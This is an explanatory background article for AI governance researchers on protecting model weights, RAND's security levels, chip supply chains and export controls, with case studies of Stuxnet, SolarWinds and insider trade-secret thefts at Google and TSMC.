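# Information Security, Semiconductor Supply Chains and Export-Control History: Background for AI Governance Research

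## The three subjects and why research on AI governance draws on them

AI governance is the study and practice of the laws, standards, institutions and norms that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Research on it draws on three subjects, each with its own literature, much of which predates modern AI. Information security is the protection of data and computer systems from people who have no right to read, alter or destroy them. Semiconductor supply-chain research examines how firms in many countries together produce computer chips, and which of those firms the others cannot do without. Export controls are laws that require a licence to send certain goods, software or knowledge abroad.

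Developers use a very large number of scarce, expensive chips to build an advanced AI system, and the result is a file. Research on AI governance therefore draws on work about supply chains and export controls to study the chips, and on information security to study how to protect the file.

### Training, weights and compute

Nearly all leading AI models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple, connected processing units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training sets these weights. During training, a computer runs examples through the network, compares the output with the desired one, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. For a language model, the examples are mostly text, split into fragments called tokens (about four tokens to three English words), and the task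 is largely to predict the next token. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes this first stage, pre-training, from post-training, in which developers refine the model on smaller, selected sets of examples and reward it for good answers. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

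Inference is the use of the finished model. When someone types a question, a computer runs it through the model's fixed weights to produce an answer. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation of a training run, but a popular product produces billions of answers. Amazon's cloud division had estimated by 2021 that inference made up 90 per cent of its workload. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) concluded that most AI compute already went to running models rather than training them. Newer "reasoning" models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, need more computation per question.

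Compute is the amount of calculation available to train or run a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. People also count compute in chips, and some use the word for the chips themselves. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per weight per token. Training a model with one trillion weights, all active at every step, on ten trillion tokens of text would therefore take 6 × 10¹² × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁵ operations. A single chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 4,750 years. Twenty thousand such chips would need 87 days, and two hundred would need 24 years, which is too long to be practical.

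The example is invented, but its scale is realistic. In a study of how to protect model weights, the US research organisation RAND (2024) cites an estimate of thousands of processor-years for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. It also cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

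After training, the weights are stored as ordinary files. At two bytes per weight, the trillion-weight model takes up two terabytes, which fit on one disk and take about four and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. RAND focused on defending the weights because they embody everything the developer paid for, including the data, the algorithmic improvements and the training compute. Thieves who copy the weights avoid that expense. They need only enough chips for inference and the model's architecture (the layout of its layers). RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might be able to infer it from them anyway. A developer cannot recall weights once they have been stolen or published.

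Copying a model's weights is the most direct way to obtain its abilities, but a developer can also use distillation, which trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Researchers have refined highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art because it needs a teacher, but it can spread abilities from models whose weights never leaked. This limits what even perfect protection of the weights could achieve.

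### From the chip factory to the stored file

An AI chip passes through several companies before it is used to train a model. The first designs it. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI processors, is "fabless", meaning that it owns no chip factory. A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, then manufactures the processor in a plant called a fab. TSMC of Taiwan does this for Nvidia's most advanced products. The buyer is usually a company that runs data centres. As of early 2024, according to Sastry and colleagues, Meta, Google and Amazon were large enough to own their compute, while most AI developers rented theirs, outside China mainly from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. An AI developer may therefore not have designed, made or bought the chips it uses. Google is an exception at almost every step, since it designs processors of its own, runs data centres and trains models, but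 it too depends on a foundry.

If the developer of the trillion-weight model needs those twenty thousand chips, its first constraint is the supply chain. A foundry can process only so many wafers a month, and it relies on machines and materials from a small number of suppliers. The structure of the industry therefore determines who gets the chips. A designer without foundry capacity cannot have its chips made, and a developer at the back of the queue has to wait even if it can pay.

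Export controls restrict who may obtain advanced processors. Before shipping them to a data centre in another country, the seller must check whether the law requires a licence for that product, buyer and use. In October 2022 the United States introduced rules to cut Chinese organisations off from the chips most relevant to AI, and it has revised the rules repeatedly since.

An AI processor is a dual-use item, meaning a good, program or piece of knowledge with both civilian and military uses. Graphics processors began as hardware for drawing images on screens, and AI researchers began using them in earnest only around 2010 to 2012. A hospital analysing images and a weapons laboratory can now use the same chip, so a customs officer can tell little about its purpose by looking at it. US export controls of 2022 and 2023 tried to separate data-centre chips from consumer products such as gaming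 chips. Sastry and colleagues warned that consumer chips were becoming powerful enough to do some of the work that the controls were meant to prevent. Trained models are dual-use too, since a model that writes working software can also help write malware.

In the data centre, technicians wire the processors into a cluster, and the developer trains the model for three months and stores the weights. From then on, who keeps control of the weights depends on information security. The number of copies grows quickly, because researchers need access for their experiments and every group of servers that handles customer requests must also hold the weights. RAND, which sorts protection into five security levels, urgently recommended keeping all copies on a small number of monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can access them. It also proposed physical limits on the bandwidth between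 those systems and the outside world, which are attractive because the file is so large. At one megabit per second, the two terabytes that left in an afternoon would take about six months to transfer.

Policymakers tend to turn to chips first, and Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why. Large clusters are detectable because they fill buildings and use a lot of power. Chips are excludable because a physical object can be withheld from a buyer. Their performance is quantifiable. They also come from a concentrated supply chain, so a government can act on a few firms instead of thousands. Data, algorithms and trained models have these properties to a much lesser degree. They are also non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use of a copy doesn't reduce anyone else's.

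The three subjects overlap, and some cases don't fit neatly into any one of them. A developer that cannot lawfully import chips may be able to rent time on chips in a third country, which is why some researchers want cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. Developers are also learning to spread training over several data centres. This weakens detectability in particular, because it has reduced many projects' dependence on large, centralised sites, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

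### Four kinds of text

AI researchers who study these subjects will read narrative histories, archival histories, engineering textbooks, and supply-chain or policy studies. Each kind of writing is prone to different errors.

Narrative histories describe events through people and firms, for a general reader. Chris Miller's *Chip War* (2022), about the chip industry and the conflicts around it, is an example familiar from AI reading lists. These books are useful for learning the order of events, who the main actors were and what they seem to have wanted. They are weak sources for current market shares or technical limits, because their figures are at best as recent as their publication. A good story can also make one person's decision look more important than it was.

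Archival historians work from the files of governments and companies and cite individual documents so that other scholars can check them. These files are the strongest evidence available of who decided what and the reasons they gave. However, states commonly keep sensitive files closed for decades, so archival work on export controls is much richer on the Cold War than on the present. One government's files also show its rivals only as its own officials saw them.

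Nothing replaces an engineering textbook for learning how the technology works, such as why the wavelength of light limits how small a pattern a machine can print, or why a login scheme fails. The physics stays the same and old kinds of attack tend to recur, but product names and manufacturing generations go out of date. A textbook is also unlikely to cover who owns the factory or what a ministry may forbid it to sell.

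Supply-chain and policy studies aim to describe the present, and they need the closest checking. RAND's study of model weights rests largely on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies and four more had worked at such companies, so they knew current practice first-hand. But their agreement that a defence works is expert judgement, not a measured rate of break-ins. The study also contains an error that shows why figures need checking. It prices inference at under $0.005 per thousand tokens and converts this to roughly $0.0065 per word. At four tokens to three words, that should be per thousand words, so the printed figure is about a thousand times too high. RAND's point that inference is cheap still holds, but anyone who copied the per-word figure would greatly overstate the price.

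Legal information goes out of date even faster than prices. Writing in February 2024, Sastry and colleagues correctly described Executive Order 14110, which required US developers to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations, as in force, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Affiliations also matter when reading the paper, because five of its 19 authors listed OpenAI, a very large user of compute, as an employer.

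Studies of China raise a further difficulty, because few of their readers can check the original sources. *China x AI Reference list* (Wagner, Siddiqui, Godek and colleagues, 2025) includes warnings about several of the works it recommends. A 2022 report on Chinese AI research from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) implies that China wants general AI for a decisive advantage over its rivals, but the compilers read the policies it quotes as aiming at market share for Chinese firms. They also note that a 2023 comparison of American and Chinese chip subsidies omits China's state-owned enterprises, which are a significant part of the country's chip industry. The compilers disclose that none of them is Chinese and that they worked as volunteers, with several hours for collecting and checking.

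### How researchers came to ask for such reading

MichaelA (2021) posted *Books and lecture series relevant to AI governance?* in July on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. MichaelA wanted books that would help with AI governance, on subjects including information security, the semiconductor industry, espionage, and the monitoring and enforcement of treaties. MichaelA reasoned that many relevant fields are larger and older than AI governance, so the best material would often be a textbook or history that had nothing to do with AI.

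The surviving thread names fourteen books, none of them about chips, information security or export controls. Several are introductions to the risks of AI, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), and others deal with war, China or European regulation. The closest is *The New Fire*, by Ben Buchanan and Andrew Imbrie, on AI and national security. Its publisher's description presents computing power as one of AI's three basic ingredients and mentions hacking tools. MichaelA added the book in March 2022 on someone else's recommendation, but had not yet read it. The request gave "bonus points" for audiobooks, which probably led people to suggest general-interest titles rather than books full of diagrams. It also came before *Chip War* and the American chip controls, which both date from 2022.

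Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, supplied much of what the thread lacked on chips. His reading list, *Transformative AI and Compute*, was last updated in November 2023, with small changes in 2024. It starts with why compute matters for AI and how companies produce and distribute chips, then covers how governments might monitor, restrict or widen access to compute, as well as compute-based forecasts. The list has well over a hundred entries, nearly all of them articles, papers, podcasts and policy studies. *Chip War* is the only title under "Books".

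The history of export control is almost absent from Heim's list. CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies agreed what not to sell to the Soviet bloc, appears only in the title of an article about a possible successor. Information security comes last, as a "bonus", although Heim gives a good reason for including it: limits on access to compute achieve little if an intruder can break into the cluster and use it. Its three entries are a career guide, a forum post that Heim co-wrote and a podcast interview.

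## Threat models and security levels

Textbooks usually divide information security into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read or copy something, integrity means that only they can change it, and availability means that they can use it when they need to. A thief who copies a model's weights breaches confidentiality, a saboteur who alters them breaches integrity, and a power cut at the data centre makes them unavailable. These goals often conflict. Keeping the weights on a disk in a locked vault protects their confidentiality, but the developer can't use them there to serve customers.

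The main textbook for readers with a policy background is Ross Anderson's *Security Engineering* (third edition, 2020). Anderson writes in the preface that security engineers need to ask what they are trying to prevent and whether the proposed mechanisms will work. A threat model states what the owner wants to protect, from whom, and what that adversary can do. A security policy briefly states the rules that would defeat the adversary. A mechanism is whatever enforces those rules, such as encryption, a locked door or software that checks logins. Assurance, as Anderson defines it in the chapter *Assurance and Sustainability*, is an estimate of how likely it is that the system will not fail in a particular way.

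Suppose a developer's threat model is an employee who has a valid login and wants to sell the model's weights. Defences that only stop outsiders do not help against this threat. The policy might be that nobody may move weights off the cluster alone. The mechanisms could include software that requires a second person's approval, an interface that lets researchers query the model without reading the weights file, and a log that researchers cannot edit. For assurance, the developer could pay an outside team to act as the dishonest employee and count how often it steals a dummy file.

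A developer that skips the threat model may protect the wrong thing. Anderson gives the example of the smartcard industry, whose formal security requirements heavily emphasized keeping the chip's design secret, although most real attacks on the cards did not require knowing it.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, is the classic source for security design principles. It deals with computers shared by many people, but its eight principles anticipate much of what RAND now recommends to AI developers. "Least privilege" means giving each user and program only the access the job requires, and RAND includes it at its lowest security level. "Separation of privilege" means requiring two keys instead of one, and RAND recommends it for sensitive access to weights. "Economy of mechanism" means keeping a design small enough to check, and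 "complete mediation" means checking every access. The other four are denying access by default, sharing as little machinery as possible between users, making protection easy to use, and "open design", which means that a defence should hold even if the attacker knows how it works. RAND's higher levels treat details of the security system as sensitive, which is compatible with open design as long as the defence would still hold without that secrecy.

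### Who guards the system and who pays when it fails

Around 2000, Anderson and several other researchers noticed that many seemingly irrational security failures made sense once they asked who stood to lose. Anderson warns in *Economics*, the eighth chapter of his book, that "you can expect trouble" when one party guards a system and another loses when it fails.

Bank fraud is the standard example. According to CyBOK's *Security Economics* (2024), part of a public guide to cyber security, bank security technology varies little between countries, but the rules about who bears a loss do vary. American banks have long had to refund customers who dispute a card transaction, usually with no questions asked, so they have a direct reason to prevent fraud. Banks that can leave the loss with the customer have less reason to. Woods and Li's University of Edinburgh course *Security Engineering*, which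 uses Anderson's chapter, applies the same reasoning to Mirai, a network of hijacked internet-connected devices. Mirai spread because manufacturers shipped devices with default passwords, and they did so because it made them more money.

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders a negative externality, and Anderson compares insecure machines on the internet to air pollution. Model weights fit this pattern in part. They are expensive to produce, so a developer has a strong reason to protect them. But if a thief uses the model for malware or weapons research, other people bear the damage. A level of security spending that makes sense for the developer can therefore be too low for society. Customers are unlikely to correct this. Anderson and Tyler Moore observed in *Information Security Economics - and Beyond* (2007) that most users cannot tell good security from bad, so developers earn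 nothing for extra effort.

Anderson also discusses the economist Hal Varian's distinction between computer defences that depend on everyone's combined effort, such as software testing, those that depend on one person's best effort, such as a good security architect's, and those that depend on the weakest link. A weakest-link defence is like a sea wall that each family on an island maintains in sections, so that the island is only as safe as the laziest family's section. Adding people makes combined-effort defences more reliable and weakest-link defences less reliable. The confidentiality of weights mostly depends on the weakest link. If a developer places copies with two cloud companies, the model is only as safe as the most careless of the three holders keeps it, which is why RAND recommends few copies and close control over each.

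A governance researcher can get most of what they need from four chapters of Anderson's book: chapter 1 for definitions, 2 for kinds of attacker, 8 for economics and 28 for assurance. Chapter 9, on systems that separate information by level of secrecy, is useful for work on compartments, and chapter 18, on tamper resistance, is useful for building controls into chips. A policy reader can skim chapters 4 to 7, which cover protocols, cryptography, access control and distributed systems. Groce, a computer scientist who reviewed the second edition, called it very long and quite technical but thought any serious lay reader could enjoy it. The third edition predates RAND's security levels for model weights by four years. Its historical asides need checking, since chapter 28 dates the collapse of the Soviet Union to 1989, two years early.

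### RAND's scale for model weights

RAND's 2024 study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, introduced the scale of security levels that researchers and companies now commonly use. Google DeepMind, for instance, has graded the protection it recommends for its models against RAND's levels. The study covers only confidentiality, meaning protection against the theft, copying or imitation of weights.

RAND ranked attackers by resources and skill in five classes, which it calls operational capacities (OC1 to OC5). It then listed 38 attack vectors, or routes by which someone could get closer to the weights, in nine categories that include software flaws, stolen logins, suppliers, physical entry and the recruitment of employees. With the help of experts, RAND scored how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), assuming a victim with only ordinary protection. It then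 assigned the defences against each vector to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1. Eight of the vectors scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for OC4 or OC5. A company needs to defend against those eight only if it expects attacks from states.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of what RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attempts | Multifactor login, regular software updates, access logs |
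| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights only on servers, tracking of copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Restricted interface to the weights, insider-threat programme, two independent security layers |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
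| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated network, protection equivalent to that for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

Each level includes everything below it. Extra effort against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another, because a thief needs only one route. SL2 leaves out dishonest insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. The definition of SL5 is worded more weakly than the others. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" them. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not currently achievable and expected any developer attempting it to need help from the national security community.

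The lower levels are better supported than the upper ones. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, which consist mostly of good ordinary practice. On SL4 and SL5, their opinions ranged from the view that SL3's measures would stop everybody to the view that no system could seriously hinder a top state's priority operation. Some also thought security was impossible unless the number of people with access to the weights fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The feasibility scores are rough too. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attack vectors, and RAND describes the results as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a mathematical average.

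*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts the frontier AI companies at broadly SL3. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum, places most of them at SL2 to SL3 and estimates that reaching SL5 could take five years of research and development. RAND did not set up its levels as a certification scheme, so neither rating is a formal certification. If these ratings are about right, the leading companies can expect to hold off criminal gangs and dishonest staff, but not a capable state that makes a serious effort. The next section covers the record of actual thefts, which is a separate test of that judgement.

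### Why know-how is harder to confine

In July 2026, RAND extended its scale from weights to algorithmic insights in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). These insights are the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper, including model architectures, ways of cleaning training data, post-training methods and tricks for faster inference. The report identifies 44 attack vectors and defines five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), matched to the same five classes of attacker. The new levels supplement protection for the weights, because someone who has the weights can work out some of the techniques behind them. A company may still choose different levels for the two, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

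These insights are valuable because they save compute. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, it halves three times in two years, so a thief who obtained two years' worth of a developer's unpublished methods could, in principle, match the developer's results from two years earlier with an eighth of the compute.

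Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the Chinese company DeepSeek to illustrate how better algorithms can offset a shortage of chips. But DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million covers only the final run, and analysts they cite put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but an insight may exist at the same time in source code, a design document, a slide for the board and the memories of everyone who worked on it, and each of these needs a different defence. Many engineers need to know a technique in order to use it, and outsiders can sometimes infer one from how a product behaves. The most valuable insights are also not necessarily complicated. The attention mechanism, which is central to the transformer architecture behind modern language models, is simple enough to leak in an overheard phone call.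 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that their experts rated exploiting personnel weaknesses and human spying as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Some of the leaks that worried them involve no spying, such as an employee saying too much at a conference.

Stolen weights give the thief a working model immediately, while a stolen training method is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to apply it. A group with few chips might therefore gain more from the weights, and a well-equipped rival might gain more from the method because it can use it in later models.

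The main defence is compartmentalisation, or dividing information so that few people or systems hold a complete insight. ISL1 and ISL2 mostly extend normal corporate practice, and ISL3 adds formal classification of information and separated networks. At ISL4 and ISL5, a company might need isolated facilities, intensive vetting and limits on remote work, travel and communication. These rules heavily burden researchers, who make progress partly by talking to one another. The evidence behind the levels is also fairly thin, since it comes from a workshop in May 2025 and follow-up interviews, with 20 experts in total. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues present the framework as a starting point and let each company decide which insights deserve protection.

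### A terabyte and a conversation

Limiting outbound data can make model weights much slower to steal. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Sending it over a connection of 100 megabits (10⁸ bits) per second takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. If the developer limits all data leaving the machines that hold the weights to one gigabyte a day, sending the same file takes 1,000 days. After almost three years, the model would probably be obsolete, and the developer's monitoring staff would have had all that time to notice the theft. RAND recommends such limits from SL4 upwards and wants hardware to enforce them, because it does not trust software with critical safeguards at that level.

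The cap of one gigabyte a day doesn't stop know-how from leaking. It allows about 11,600 bytes a second, so a page of notes, at perhaps 3,000 bytes, gets through in a quarter of a second. A researcher can also explain a training method in person, without using the network.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits, even for protecting weights. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Who is right depends partly on what the machines are used for. If a typical language model answer is 2,000 bytes, a cap of one gigabyte a day allows 500,000 answers, which may well be enough for a research team. A public service that gives 100 million answers a day sends out 200 gigabytes, and a cap that allowed this would also let a terabyte of weights out in five days. The cap therefore suits storage and internal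 research much better than a popular product. It also does not stop someone from carrying out a disk, or prevent distillation, which relies on the model's ordinary answers.

### Security on paper

The main objection to any graded scheme is that a company can earn the grade without being secure. Anderson distinguishes assurance (whether a system will work) from compliance (satisfying other people that it will). The history in his *Assurance and Sustainability* strongly supports the objection.

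From 1985 to 2000, the US National Security Agency (NSA) tested computers for government use under criteria known as the Orange Book. The government relied on the results, so it had good reason to want honest ones, but an evaluation could take two or three years and the approved products were always obsolete. European governments then introduced a scheme in which vendors chose and paid the testing laboratory. Vendors looked for the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions or charge the least. In theory, a laboratory that cut corners could lose its licence, but none ever did.

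Under the Common Criteria, the international scheme that followed in the 1990s, vendors still paid for most evaluations. Companies wrote requirements they could easily meet and left the difficult parts of a product out of scope, and some certified devices turned out to be vulnerable. In FIPS 140, a separate American standard for cryptographic devices, level 3 is easy to obtain but very few products reach level 4, so vendors advertise an informal "level 3.5". The step from SL3 to SL4 on RAND's scale is similarly steep, because developers may have to rebuild parts of their data centres, and companies will be tempted to describe themselves as somewhere in between.

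RAND replies that the levels are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and it defines each level by the attackers a system can withstand. The listed measures are only an estimate of the minimum needed, so a company that implemented every SL3 measure and still lost its weights to a criminal gang was not at SL3. RAND also includes tests that are hard to pass with paperwork alone. At SL3, a well-funded outside team attacks the system, and at SL4, testers repeatedly try to remove the weights. Without a common scale, each company would decide for itself what counts as secure, and outsiders would have no way to compare companies.

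The levels are more than a checklist because they are defined by whether capable attackers fail. Outsiders can rarely observe this, however, since the most advanced intrusions tend to go unnoticed for years, so it matters a great deal who does the checking. In a separate study of compliance, RAND outlines several options: standards that a government enforces on developers of high-risk models, a government programme that authorises developers for federal use, an industry consortium that certifies its members, and self-regulation with closer government help.

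Anderson's history suggests that evaluations work better when the party relying on the result controls them. The federal programme comes closest to that, although it could be as slow as the Orange Book evaluations. A consortium that depends on the companies it certifies would face much the same temptation as the European laboratories. Any of these schemes would have to repeat its tests regularly, because developers constantly change their systems and a certificate covers only the version tested.

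## What recorded thefts and intrusions teach

The view that leading AI companies can hold off criminals and dishonest staff, but not a capable state, rests mostly on expert judgement. Documented thefts and intrusions provide separate evidence and are useful for testing three ideas that textbooks tend to treat abstractly: the isolated system, the trusted supplier and the insider.

### The isolated system: Stuxnet

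RAND asks for an "air-gapped" system, one with no network connection to the outside world, at SL5. The best-known attack on such a system used Stuxnet, a self-spreading program (a worm) that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Journalists and researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially acknowledged it. The journalist Kim Zetter tells the story in *Countdown to Zero Day* (2014), whose title refers to software flaws that the maker does not yet know about.

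The Iranian plant's control computers had no internet connection, but the people who maintained them still had to bring in software and data, and the Stuxnet worm came in the same way. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. In December 2010 the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 installed centrifuges. Iran replaced them, and analysts still disagree about how far the attack delayed its nuclear programme. There is no reliable figure for the financial cost to Iran.

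A Belarusian antivirus company identified the Stuxnet worm in June 2010. The security firm Symantec later found that someone had submitted an early version to a public virus-scanning service in November 2007. The worm therefore went unrecognised for at least two years and seven months, even though a copy was available to specialists.

Stuxnet's attackers got into Natanz despite its isolated systems, but the isolation forced them to rely on people who could enter the building. In 2019, five years after Zetter's book, she and the Dutch journalist Huib Modderkolk cited anonymous sources who said that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence had helped get the worm inside. If they were right, the isolation failed because of an insider.

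Stuxnet is weaker evidence about the theft of model weights. Its creators only had to get a worm of about half a megabyte into a network, while a thief would have to get a trillion-weight model out, a two-terabyte file four million times larger. Stuxnet is better evidence about the risk of someone tampering with a model on an isolated network, a risk that RAND's security levels do not cover.

### The trusted supplier: SolarWinds

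SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software helps organisations monitor their networks. The US Government Accountability Office reported in January 2022 that intruders had entered the company's own network as early as January 2019. The US government identified the intruders as Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. They hid code in Orion updates, which customers began installing in spring 2020. The updates really did come from SolarWinds, so a customer who checked their origin would have found nothing wrong.

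About 18,000 SolarWinds customers received a tampered update. In February 2021, the White House said that the intruders had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, a total equal to roughly 0.6 per cent of those customers. Russia's SVR evidently chose its targets for espionage. At the Justice Department, for example, it may have accessed about 3 per cent of email accounts. FireEye, a security company, uncovered the campaign in December 2020 while investigating a theft of its own tools. By then, the intruders had been inside SolarWinds for up to 23 months and had been reaching its customers for about nine.

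Nobody has published a reliable total for the damage. SolarWinds agreed to pay $26 million to settle a lawsuit by its shareholders, but its customers had to pay for their own investigations and repairs. Anderson warns about this mismatch of incentives.

The case complicates standard security advice, because regular updates are among the most basic defences and belong to SL1. Refusing updates would still be a mistake, because amateurs can exploit old flaws, whereas corrupting a major supplier takes considerable skill. A better response is to apply least privilege to suppliers as well as staff. Network-monitoring software needs broad access, but it rarely needs to contact arbitrary computers on the internet. An AI developer can restrict its cloud provider's tools and outside code libraries in the same way.

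### The insider: Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, and his job gave him legitimate access to documents about the data centres where Google trains its models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than two thousand pages containing trade secrets to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI processors, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. RAND's newer insight levels cover this kind of know-how. During the same period, Ding worked with one Chinese start-up and began founding another, Zhisuan, without telling Google.

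Google nearly caught Ding early. The Wire China reported from the trial that security staff noticed in early December 2023 that he had uploaded 66 files, some with information about employees. They suspected he was about to change jobs and recruit colleagues. In a video interview with an investigator on 8 December, Ding denied having another job. He also signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and the investigator closed the case. By then Ding had uploaded more than 14,000 pages.

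On 29 December, Google received a tip that Ding had pitched his company to investors in Beijing. He had resigned three days earlier, according to *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (Tucker, 2024). Investigators then searched the activity logs from his work laptop and found hundreds of uploaded files, more than 19 months after the first upload. Google already had the logs but examined them fully only after an outsider's tip.

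A jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions, which required proof that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria wrote that there was no sign at trial that Ding's colleagues in China "were affiliated with the government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). On 1 September, he sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison for the trade-secret thefts and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*.

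The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts (ETV Bharat, *Beijing Blasts US Sanctions On 5 Chinese Firms Tied To Ex-Google Engineer*, 2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The department's January press release, which calls the case the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, is therefore not a reliable source for the outcome.

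In October, the State Department also sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three firms linked to it. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. But in The Wire China's account of the trial, Ding signed an agreement in November 2023 that gave the programme a 7 per cent stake.

The harm to Google is hard to establish. Ding's lawyers argued that the company suffered no actual loss, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the files to anyone. Ding also struggled to sell his expertise. A recruiter passed on one Chinese company's worry that Google engineers may not adapt well elsewhere because Google builds so much of its own infrastructure. Three investment firms declined to fund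 the first start-up's AI project. This fits the view that stolen methods are worth little on their own, though a well-equipped rival might benefit from them for years without Google being able to prove it.

Ding told a Chinese business partner that Google's documents were confidential, but that what a person knew was no longer confidential after they left the job. Whether or not a court would agree, Google could trace the pages he copied but had no comparable way to find out what he explained from memory.

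### The insider: TSMC

The TSMC leak involved a dishonest insider and a trusted supplier. Chen Li-ming, a former TSMC engineer, had moved to the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese chipmaking-equipment company that supplies TSMC. From the second half of 2023 to the first half of 2025, he repeatedly asked engineers still at TSMC for confidential information. This included trade secrets about the equipment TSMC uses to etch wafers, or remove material from them, in its advanced 2-nanometre process, according to Taipei Times' *Offenders sentenced up to 10 years for spying on TSMC* (2026). Chen wanted to help his new employer improve its machines and win more orders. ARY News' *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer in trade secrets case* (2026) reports that the court found he acted to improve his own job performance.

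The reported 2-nanometre material concerned etching, which is only one part of making a chip, so describing the case as the theft of TSMC's 2-nanometre process overstates it. Investigators also found other TSMC secrets in Tokyo Electron's cloud storage, including manufacturing technology for chips below the 14-nanometre generation. Tokyo Electron said it had no evidence that the 2-nanometre technology had reached third parties. TSMC discovered irregularities through an internal investigation and reported them to the authorities on 8 July 2025, up to two years after the leak began.

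Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected the last appeals of two former TSMC employees on 30 July 2026 (Taipei Times, 2026). Chen Li-ming must serve ten years and Chen Wei-chieh six. The two engineers who had supplied Chen Li-ming received three and two years and did not appeal. A Tokyo Electron employee who received a suspended sentence for destroying evidence was then still appealing.

The court also fined Tokyo Electron's subsidiary NT$150 million (about US$4.6 million), suspended on condition that the company pay NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury. The company did not appeal. It had admitted the offence, cooperated with investigators and settled with TSMC, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (*台積電洩密案 東京威力公司不上訴確定*). These payments give the clearest public figure for the cost of the leak, but they come from a settlement and a court penalty, not a measurement of the loss.

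Chen's sentence is about ten times as long as Ding's, but the ratio is a poor measure of the harm each did. The heaviest American charges failed because prosecutors did not prove the required link to a foreign government. Taiwan convicted Chen under a national security law that protects listed "core key technologies", although the beneficiary was a supplier from a friendly country. A chipmaker or AI developer whose threat model included only rival states would have missed him.

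### Four histories of hacking

Clifford Stoll's *The Cuckoo's Egg* (1989) is about detection. Stoll was an astronomer who helped run the computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California. In August 1986, he looked into a 75-cent discrepancy in the accounts and found an intruder. Stoll let the man continue, recorded his activity and planted fake documents to keep him connected. After nearly a year, the trail led to a hacker in West Germany who was selling what he found to the Soviet KGB. The computers are long obsolete, but the case still shows why small anomalies, like Google's 66 files, are worth pursuing.

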